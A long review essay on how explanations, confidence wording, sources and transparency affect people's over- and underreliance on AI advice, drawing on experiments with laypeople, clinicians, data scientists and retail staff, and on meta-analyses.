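People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which it happened to do so. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

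But their own answers did not improve. Most participants were not experts on the multiple-choice questions, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert. Nobody in the experiment used a system that always worded its answers this way, so the improvement in their estimates is also a projection.

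The remedy also requires the model to estimate its own accuracy well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Users who trust the models' stated confidence will therefore be misled most on hard questions, where they are most likely to need help.

### Sources and evidence

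A user can check an answer against other information instead of judging it by its explanation. Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources encourage this. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary assistant called Theta answered each question first and was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table is the average of two figures: people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

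| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than five, so overall accuracy rose slightly. The increase for wrong answers could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about six points with 308 responses in each cell.

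The evidence that explanations cause harm is stronger when contradictory ones are considered separately. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, 69.7% of those with contradictory explanations and about 73% of those with no explanation. However, the researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. In a smaller study, with 16 people per group, Si and colleagues also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that contradictions could reduce it.

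Sources had the more desirable effect of raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. People with sources but no explanation accepted fewer right answers than people with explanations. They were more confident in their final answers than people who saw only Theta's answer, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases they also spent longer on each question, an average of 1.39 minutes compared with 0.89.

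The best choice depends on how accurate the model is. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table whatever the model's accuracy, sources alone would produce more correct decisions only if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate model, adding an explanation would produce more correct decisions, because people would accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding the model's errors might still prefer sources alone.

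Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who choose to click may be more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some of the sources language models cite. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, mentions research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support.

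People look at evidence more often when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI to check eight claims, with two relevant documents available in the same window. All but three people opened at least one document. Participants could use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

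Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of its certainty and 35.5% with neither. But explanations made people less thorough. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Opening fewer documents could matter more when an explanation misrepresents the evidence.

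Warren and colleagues also found that trust in the AI correlated negatively with how often people used the evidence (−0.29) and positively with how often they used the explanations (0.26). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes these as links with "self-reported reliance", but the participants were rating their trust. The correlations are fairly weak and don't show that reading evidence reduces trust. People may check the evidence because they already distrust the AI, as one participant suggested: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

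Across all the study's participants, those who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43), yet the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in use of the verdicts, so these results can hardly both be right. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

Making evidence more prominent can also lower trust without changing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched individual claims in a language model's answers about research papers with the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this display than with an ordinary one, but did not rely on it significantly less. This may be partly because several of them were short of time and so made few edits. A study this small could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

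In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) told people directly what was wrong with an answer. Participants compared two responses to the same question, one of which was based on better documents, and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with truthful explanations. For example, the explanations listed the sources behind the better response and warned that the other had "no traceable origin". Participants favoured the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

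This is a large change, but only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants judged each pair twice in a row, so they may have guessed that the new information was supposed to change their minds. Some ignored it when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. The researchers knew which response was worse because they had made it worse on purpose, but an ordinary chatbot would have to detect its own unsupported answers before it could warn anyone.

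## Studies of clinicians, data scientists and working organisations

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers whose decisions affected nobody. Experts might do better because they know the subject. A doctor, for example, may notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit the patient. Researchers have therefore run similar experiments with hospital doctors, radiologists, psychiatrists and data scientists. Most of these experiments test whether expertise helps but not whether real stakes help, because the clinicians usually judged written cases or old X-rays and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The main exception is an experiment at a fashion company.

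### Biased advice about hospital patients

Regulatory guidance in the US has called for medical AI to come with explanations, partly so that clinicians can catch its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians do this in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. For each patient they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a likely cause.

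The first two cases came without AI and measured the clinicians' own accuracy, which was 73.0%. The next six came with a model's predictions. Three of these were from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, in which colours on the X-ray marked the areas that had mattered most to the model. Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these levels of accuracy:

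| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The researchers intended the explanations to reveal that the model was biased, and they expected clinicians to stop relying on it as a result. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the colours showed that the model relied entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patient didn't have, and the explanations did little to prevent these errors.

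With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They could have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered nearly two thirds of the 11.3-point loss, so the result is too uncertain for a hospital to depend on. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that explanations make experts more gullible, since the clinicians who saw them did slightly better with both models.

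The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that clinicians can't catch bad advice even when they see the model's logic. This overstates the result, because the experiment measured an average loss of accuracy, not whether anyone caught a particular mistake.

It is surprising that the explanations did not help the clinicians more, because students in the experiment with cats and dogs became suspicious of a classifier when the highlights fell on the background. Perhaps more of the students understood what the highlights meant. A doctor who does not know that colour outside the lungs means the model is using the wrong evidence may see no reason to distrust it. The clinicians were also younger than average for their profession and took part through a website. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand such explanations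 better.

### Pointing to the problem on an X-ray

Another experiment compared two types of explanation among 220 US physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. About 82% of the 220 were still in training, as residents or fellows. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two.

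Some physicians saw a *local* explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. Others saw a *global* one, which put the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Three expert radiologists had prepared both. Physicians made the correct diagnosis this often:

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

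Physicians did significantly better with the boxes when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error is roughly eight points. Most physicians got the diagnosis wrong after wrong advice, whichever explanation they saw. The study had no group without AI, so it is unclear how many of them would have been right on their own.

Some of the gain came from abnormalities that are easy to overlook. On one X-ray, 64% of physicians diagnosed a broken rib after correct advice with a box, compared with 46% after correct advice with a typical example. This fits the theory that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, because a physician who knows where to look can see whether the rib is broken. If the theory is right, a box around a harmless part of the X-ray should also expose a wrong answer, but there was no sign that the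 boxes did this.

The researchers warn that boxes may increase overreliance, because boxes raised a measure they call "simple trust" for both right and wrong advice. This measure is how far a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. But it rises whenever people reach the same decision faster, and physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box, compared with 23 on advice with a typical example. A box may take less time to look at than a second X-ray. The nearly equal accuracy after wrong advice suggests that the boxes mainly saved time and did not persuade many more physicians to accept mistakes.

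These effects did not appear in the physicians' own ratings. The type of explanation did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Radiologists rated correct advice as more useful than incorrect advice, by 1.23 points on a scale from −4 to 4. The gap was only 0.39 among the other physicians, so expertise seems to have helped people recognise bad advice at least some of the time.

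*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) found the benefit described in its title, but the experiment couldn't detect overreliance because all the advice in it was correct.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) provides more convincing support for explanations. Radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Those helped by a black-box AI had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and those who also saw explanations had 83.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

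Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of diseased images that people identify and the share of healthy images that they correctly clear. Both groups found 90.4% of the disease. The share of healthy images they cleared must therefore have been

$$2 \times 79.1 - 90.4 = 67.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 83.8 - 90.4 = 77.2\%$$

The explanations reduced false alarms from about 32% of healthy images to 23%, without causing radiologists to miss more disease. This is a substantial benefit, since a false alarm can mean further scans and weeks of worry. The main problem in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment was also diagnosing illness that wasn't there, but the explanations did little to help. One difference is that radiologists specialise in reading X-rays, while hospital doctors have many other duties. Another is that Jabbour and colleagues built their biased model to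 make systematic errors.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Clinicians can inspect an X-ray, but it is much harder for them to check whether a drug will suit a patient. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts on psychiatric drugs had scored 24 possible choices for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and clinicians received the score of the drug they picked.

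Each clinician judged five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Eight recommendations were the experts' top choice and four were poor choices. The researchers attributed each one to a different model, so that clinicians could not learn how reliable any model was. The recommendations came with one of these explanations or none:

- A *placebo* said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
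- A *feature-based* explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to it.
- A *heuristic* explanation gave relevant rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. With it, they scored as follows:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
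| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians with advice averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it, while copying every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Incorrect recommendations significantly lowered their scores, and correct ones did not significantly improve them. Underreliance was the larger problem, because the clinicians would have gained most from following the advice more often.

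Adding a feature-based explanation to a wrong recommendation did not significantly lower clinicians' scores (0.262, against 0.298 with an unexplained wrong recommendation). Clinicians who saw the explained wrong recommendation did score significantly lower than clinicians with no advice, and no other type of explanation produced a significant drop, but that comparison combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the bad recommendation. The placebo explanation also had no clear effect, which is some evidence against the idea that any explanation at all makes people more compliant.

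Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning followed 5% of the recommendations, while those who were not familiar at all followed 34%. Yet clinicians who reported more familiarity rated the recommendations as *more* useful, were more confident and made worse choices. Their attitudes may have differed from their behaviour. Some may also have answered carelessly, since the researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. A fifth of the participants claimed extreme familiarity with machine learning, which seems high for a group made up mainly of psychiatrists in 2019.

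### Explanations that clinicians find familiar

Clinicians often say that explanations increase their trust in AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. In one of the studies, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. In another, 295 physicians in Taiwan said they would be more inclined to use an AI whose results they could understand. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) also reports that many studies link explainability with physicians' trust. Such answers don't show whether the added trust is deserved.

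Higher trust is not a reliable sign of better decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a gain in accuracy in its title, but clinicians trusted the AI less when it showed how each symptom had contributed to its prediction (an average rating of 4.62) than they trusted the Centor score (4.95), a simple points system that doctors have long used for sore throats. When the AI displayed its performance statistics, they rated their trust in it at 4.65. The Centor score is both a transparent model and a familiar one, so these ratings don't show which quality earned it the extra trust.

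Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) suggest that familiarity matters a good deal to radiologists using an AI to work out how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning, and found an abstract format of little use. When explanations let them verify individual lesions, their confidence rose if the AI agreed with what they saw and fell if it had made a mistake. Calibrated trust should work this way, but the interviews did not test the radiologists' decisions.

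A familiar format can also mislead. In a 2026 experiment, radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model explained its reasoning step by step, which also helped them rely on the model more appropriately. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it instead gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely draw up themselves. The familiar format may have reassured them, but a list also contains less reasoning to check.

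### Data scientists and the tools made for them

Shen suggests that developers should inspect models on behalf of users, as the researchers did in the apartment experiments. This works only if the people who build models understand what they see. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which model builders did not understand what they saw. In one, Kaur and other researchers found that data scientists overused interpretability tools and took the existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate.

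For the 2024 experiment, 119 people with experience of machine learning explored a data set and a model, then answered questions about both. They worked in an online programming notebook with one of five setups:

- A control group had the usual tools, with no built-in explanations.
- Two groups saw fixed charts. One group's charts came from a transparent model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and the other's came from SHAP explanations of a black box.
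- Two groups had interactive software, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard for the transparent model or Google's What-If Tool for the black box.

The researchers give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. It predicts that a 37-year-old in a family of three, with a $52.55 ticket, survived. A larger family or a $10 ticket would reverse the prediction. Changing the age to 70 would not, even though older passengers were less likely to survive, because this passenger was in first class, which altered the effect of age.

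Someone glancing at a chart of age and survival could easily stop at the plausible answer. Economists and psychologists call this *satisficing*, or settling for an option that seems good enough without comparing all the alternatives. It is part of *bounded rationality*, the idea that people reason sensibly within limits of time, information and attention. Satisficing is usually harmless, and people rely on it for everyday choices such as a meal or a film.

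People with the fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues had hoped interactive software would make people think harder. It took more mental effort and people found it less usable, but they still settled for inaccurate answers. Prior experience with machine learning did not seem to prevent this. In exploratory analyses, people who answered accurately tended to be more sceptical and less confident, and to find their tools harder to use.

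The time difference suggests how the charts did harm. People without charts had to work out the answers from the data, and they probably learned something by doing so. The others had a chart that gave them an answer that looked complete. This resembles overreliance on a model's advice, except that people relied too much on their first reading of the explanation. The experiment measured how well people understood the model, not how often they would have followed its predictions, so it isn't direct evidence of overreliance on advice.

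This finding weakens the case for leaving inspection to experts, because being able to see inside a model was not enough even for people who work with models. But they were examining an unfamiliar model for a study. Someone responsible for a bank's lending model would have weeks to examine it and colleagues to point out mistakes.

### Overruling a simple algorithm at a fashion company

Transparency seems to have made employees at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, rely on a model too little. This is the opposite of the main claim about transparency, which is that it makes people rely on a model too much. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees called allocators, who decided how many of each product to send to each store.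 The wrong number leaves a store with either a shortage or unsold goods.

Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes the two algorithms that the allocators used, each for half of their decisions. The interpretable one was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a store had sold 20 handbags last week and 10 in each of the two weeks before (these numbers are invented). The algorithm would predict

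$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 = 15$$

The other was a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays. Allocators could not easily follow how it reached its recommendations.

DeStefano and colleagues report that when allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the black-box model than from the interpretable one, and achieved better results with it. The two algorithms performed about equally well in these cases, so a better algorithm does not explain the difference. Brown's account makes it fairly clear that the cause was allocators overruling the interpretable algorithm, which led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue. In the terms used for the earlier experiments, this was underreliance, because the advice they rejected was better than what they replaced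 it with.

The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, 10 of them decision makers, to find out why. They call their first explanation *overconfident troubleshooting*. When a recommendation looked wrong, allocators tried to work out the cause. The simple formula let them invent an explanation, which they couldn't do when the calculation was hidden. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that last week's 20 sales were a one-off and send 10. That may be right, but random variation also produces weeks like that, and the allocator can't tell which it was.

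The second explanation is *social proofing*. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the black-box model, which reassured them when they were unsure. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to this reassurance combined with the difficulty of questioning the model.

The two algorithms differed in transparency, in the information they used and in who had helped to build them, so the experiment isolates the effect of transparency much less well than the apartment studies, which changed only the display. An allocator might have accepted the black-box recommendation because it accounted for next week's promotion, or because a trusted colleague had tested it. To isolate transparency, the company would have had to hide the workings of the simple formula from some allocators, or involve their colleagues equally in both algorithms. The interviews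 make overconfident troubleshooting a plausible cause, but they can't show how much of the difference it caused.

Still, the result comes from people doing their own jobs with real money at stake, and it can reasonably be reconciled with the apartment experiments. Laypeople in an online study have no strong opinion about Manhattan prices and may simply adopt the formula, whereas allocators have opinions about every store and can easily find objections to a formula that uses only three weeks of sales. Dzindolet's idea that people compare a machine with themselves supports this explanation, since experts who understand a very simple algorithm will probably expect to beat it. If this is right, transparency could cause novices to rely on a model too much and experts too little. None of these studies gave both groups the same task, so this remains a guess.

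The fashion retailer Zara had a similar problem with a tool that recommended prices. IESE Business School reports that most managers were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then gave managers easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had achieved, and those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. The feedback clarified the results of their decisions rather than how the tool worked, so it is closer to telling students how many soldiers they and the detector had missed. Explaining the formula gives experts more to dispute, whereas such feedback can correct their overconfidence.

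### How people question chatbots

Most users of AI are neither experts nor participants in an experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, from November 2026, examines what people do in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. It uses 489,283 pairs of messages, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and these replies fell into three groups:

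- *Checking* asks for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- *Challenging* disputes the answer or offers a correction.
- *Accepting* continues the conversation without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time. It is unclear whether this reflects healthy scepticism or too little checking, because nobody established whether the answers were right. All four counts in the table of measures introduced at the start are therefore missing, and the data don't distinguish a user who questioned a correct answer from one who questioned an invented fact. The "accepting" category is also too broad, since it includes anyone who silently ignored the answer or looked it up elsewhere before asking about something else.

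In the recorded conversations, about 32% of answers used phrases that appealed to research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Users may have seen more links than this, because exported conversations can lose source links that appeared on the screen.

Appeals to authority and expressions of uncertainty were generally associated with more checking and challenging. Expressions of uncertainty were linked slightly more closely to checking, especially when people wanted technical help. Among people seeking information, answers that came with a reasoning trace were more likely to draw a challenge than a request for evidence. This may be because the reasoning gives people something specific to dispute. But models that display reasoning may also attract harder questions or more demanding users, a possibility that the experiments with reasoning traces could rule out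 but an observational study can't.

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. A user who has just questioned an answer is more likely to question the next one, largely because certain conversations prompt questions throughout. This pattern therefore does not show that getting someone to check once will make them check habitually.

The study's sample and labels also have limitations. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to have them collected, and people may be more likely to share conversations that went unusually well or badly. The study excluded anyone who read an answer and left, though people who act on an answer without replying may trust it most. One person reviewed a sample of the automatic labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. The review did not cover messages labelled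 as accepting, so it is unknown how many checks or challenges the program missed.

Trust is an attitude, and a transcript contains only what people typed. "Are you sure?" can come from someone who doubts the chatbot or from someone who trusts it to admit a mistake. Opening a source would tell either user more than asking the system that made the claim, but transcripts don't include those clicks.

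## Meta-analyses and the limits of the study designs

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can detect an effect too small for any single study to find. But it can hide disagreement, because an average near zero may come from studies that all found no effect or from some that found benefit and others that found harm.

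*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled results on trust. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared the accuracy of people's decisions with explained and unexplained advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether people and AI do better together than apart. None of the four meta-analyses pooled overreliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept.

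| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Data | Average effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | Explainability and trust | 90 studies | Correlation of 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218) | 78% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy with explained and unexplained advice | 11 comparisons, 999 people | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Haag | Accuracy with explained and unexplained advice | 68 comparisons, 7,706 people | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
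| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 results, 106 experiments | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | The same experiments | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |

Each effect except the correlation is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In the studies that Schemmer and colleagues pooled for their estimate, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was between about 5 and 12 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain.

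### Rated trust

A correlation of 0.196 is weak, because it means differences in explainability account for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis also report enough spread between studies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37, depending on the setting.

A correlation can't establish that explainability causes trust, although Atf and Lewis treat the relationship this way. People who already trust a system may also rate it as easier to understand. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis did not consider whether the systems deserved the trust, so their analysis can't show whether explainability correlates with calibrated or misplaced trust.

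### Accuracy

Schemmer and colleagues had too little data to conclude much about explanations. Their average effect is close to zero, but they estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which covers both substantial harm and substantial benefit. Two of their 11 comparisons tested only a confidence score, which they counted as an explanation. Haag counted confidence scores as part of ordinary AI advice, so the two analyses don't measure quite the same effect.

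Haag's meta-analysis included nearly eight times as many participants and found a small benefit, but the benefit was smaller in the better studies. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they excluded participants after assigning them to groups, and 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in studies with a low risk. Leaving out the four high-risk studies reduced the overall average to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant.

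Highlighted features, similar examples and counterfactuals (what would have to change to get a different answer) did not differ significantly in their effects. Removing five unusual results cut I² from 50% to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most results are therefore consistent with a very small effect, though a few conditions produced much larger benefits or losses.

These averages cover only part of the evidence. Haag included only tasks in which each decision was right or wrong, which leaves out price estimates like those in the apartment experiments. None of the three kinds of explanation includes the written arguments that language models produce. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies only up to June 2023, and Atf and Lewis focused mainly on AI that doesn't generate text or images. We can therefore learn little from the pooled results about reasoning traces or chatbots.

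Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did much better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed either result. The researchers suggest that future studies pay less attention to these two features and more to how to divide work between people and AI.

That advice seems a little too strong. The estimated effect of explanations came from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Those differences could easily hide an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison in Haag is more direct, because each study included a group that received advice without explanations.

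### How trust can rise while accuracy barely changes

If half the people in a study saw explanations, a correlation of 0.2 between seeing them and trust would mean that the two groups' average trust differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the average effect on accuracy in Haag. The two results are compatible because trust affects accuracy only indirectly.

Suppose that explanations raise trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of trust raises acceptance of advice by 0.3 standard deviations. Acceptance then rises by 0.12 standard deviations. If acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is 1.8 points. Suppose also that the AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and that acceptance rises equally for right and wrong answers. The gain in accuracy is

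$$1.8 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

I chose these figures for illustration, so the result's match with the average in Haag means little. But the example shows that explanations could produce the pooled results just by making people slightly more willing to accept advice from an AI that is usually right, without helping anyone tell right advice from wrong. A single experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small gain, far more than any of the experiments described so far had.

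Schemmer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the nine articles they analysed. They write that explanations might improve decisions by making people accept more advice, which helps only if the AI is better than they are, or by helping people tell right advice from wrong. They found evidence of the first effect in three articles and of the second in only one. In a study of insulin doses, for instance, people followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, whether or not it was right.

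An average can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Schemmer and colleagues describe a study by Carton and colleagues in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Explanations tended to make them miss more toxic comments but label fewer harmless ones as toxic, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The difference would still matter to a moderator who mainly wants to protect users from abuse.

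### Long runs of similar tasks

Most experiments give participants many similar cases in a row, often between 20 and 50. People may get bored and start accepting whatever the AI suggests. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this with 47 participants, who read 50 short biographies and picked an occupation for each from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and some participants also saw highlighted words explaining it.

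The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with one wrong suggestion in each, and shuffled the order. Some people did all 50 in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks.

Among people who did everything in one session, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. The order was random, so harder cases at the end can't explain the rise. This is fairly good evidence that overreliance grows during a typical experiment.

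It is less clear that fatigue was responsible. People may simply trust an AI more as they get used to it, which would also happen outside a study. The short sessions should have separated these possibilities, but their participants were no less overreliant overall. Many of them found ten sessions annoying, so the design may not have made the work less tiring. Overreliance in the short sessions rose with explanations and fell slightly without them. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat this difference with caution, since each condition had only about a dozen people.

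Even if long runs of cases increase overreliance, that doesn't explain why people with explanations sometimes accept more wrong advice than people without them, because both groups usually face the same number of cases. Fatigue could widen the gap if tired people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or narrow it if they stop reading explanations. Long runs are also realistic for some jobs, such as radiology, where a doctor may read dozens of scans in a day, but not for decisions people rarely make, such as choosing a mortgage.

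### Who takes part and what they stand to lose

All the studies that Schemmer and colleagues analysed recruited people online. Someone earning a few cents per answer has little reason to check advice carefully. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents instead of one cent. Low pay therefore probably makes overreliance look worse than it would be in a job with serious consequences.

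Careless participants can also ignore the AI, however, and professionals make similar mistakes. Biased advice misled hospital clinicians, and physicians who received bad advice about an X-ray usually got the diagnosis wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gains from people and AI working together didn't differ significantly between types of participant. This is some evidence that the results aren't limited to online workers, although the clinicians in these experiments weren't treating real patients.

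### When and how often the advice is wrong

The apartment experiments put the odd apartments at or near the end so that people would not lose trust in the model too early. This suits a study of how people respond to a first serious mistake. But someone who has just seen ten sensible predictions is probably less suspicious than someone who saw a bad one at the start. Given this and the rise in overreliance that Zhang and colleagues observed, a late error may produce a higher rate of overreliance than the same error placed earlier.

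Making wrong advice unusually common exaggerates the harm from overreliance. If people accept ten percentage points more of the wrong answers, they make five extra mistakes per 100 questions when 50% of the answers are wrong, but only 0.5 when 5% are. It may also make people more careful than usual, because those who catch an AI making obvious mistakes may start to ignore it, as seems to have happened with the book reviews. An experiment with many planted errors could therefore underestimate how often people would miss a rare one.

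### An AI better than its users

In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

The researchers give two examples from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

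| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. This is plausible because averaging the two sets of answers couldn't produce 90% on the birds.

With the hotel reviews, an explanation that persuaded people to follow the AI every time would have raised their accuracy to 73%, even though they would have accepted every wrong answer. Alufaisan and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's own accuracy, which makes it hard to compare explanations across studies that used AIs of different accuracy.

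### Questionnaires and behaviour

Much of the pooled evidence on trust comes from questionnaires, which predict behaviour rather poorly. In the fact-checking experiment that Sun describes, trust ratings explained about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations.

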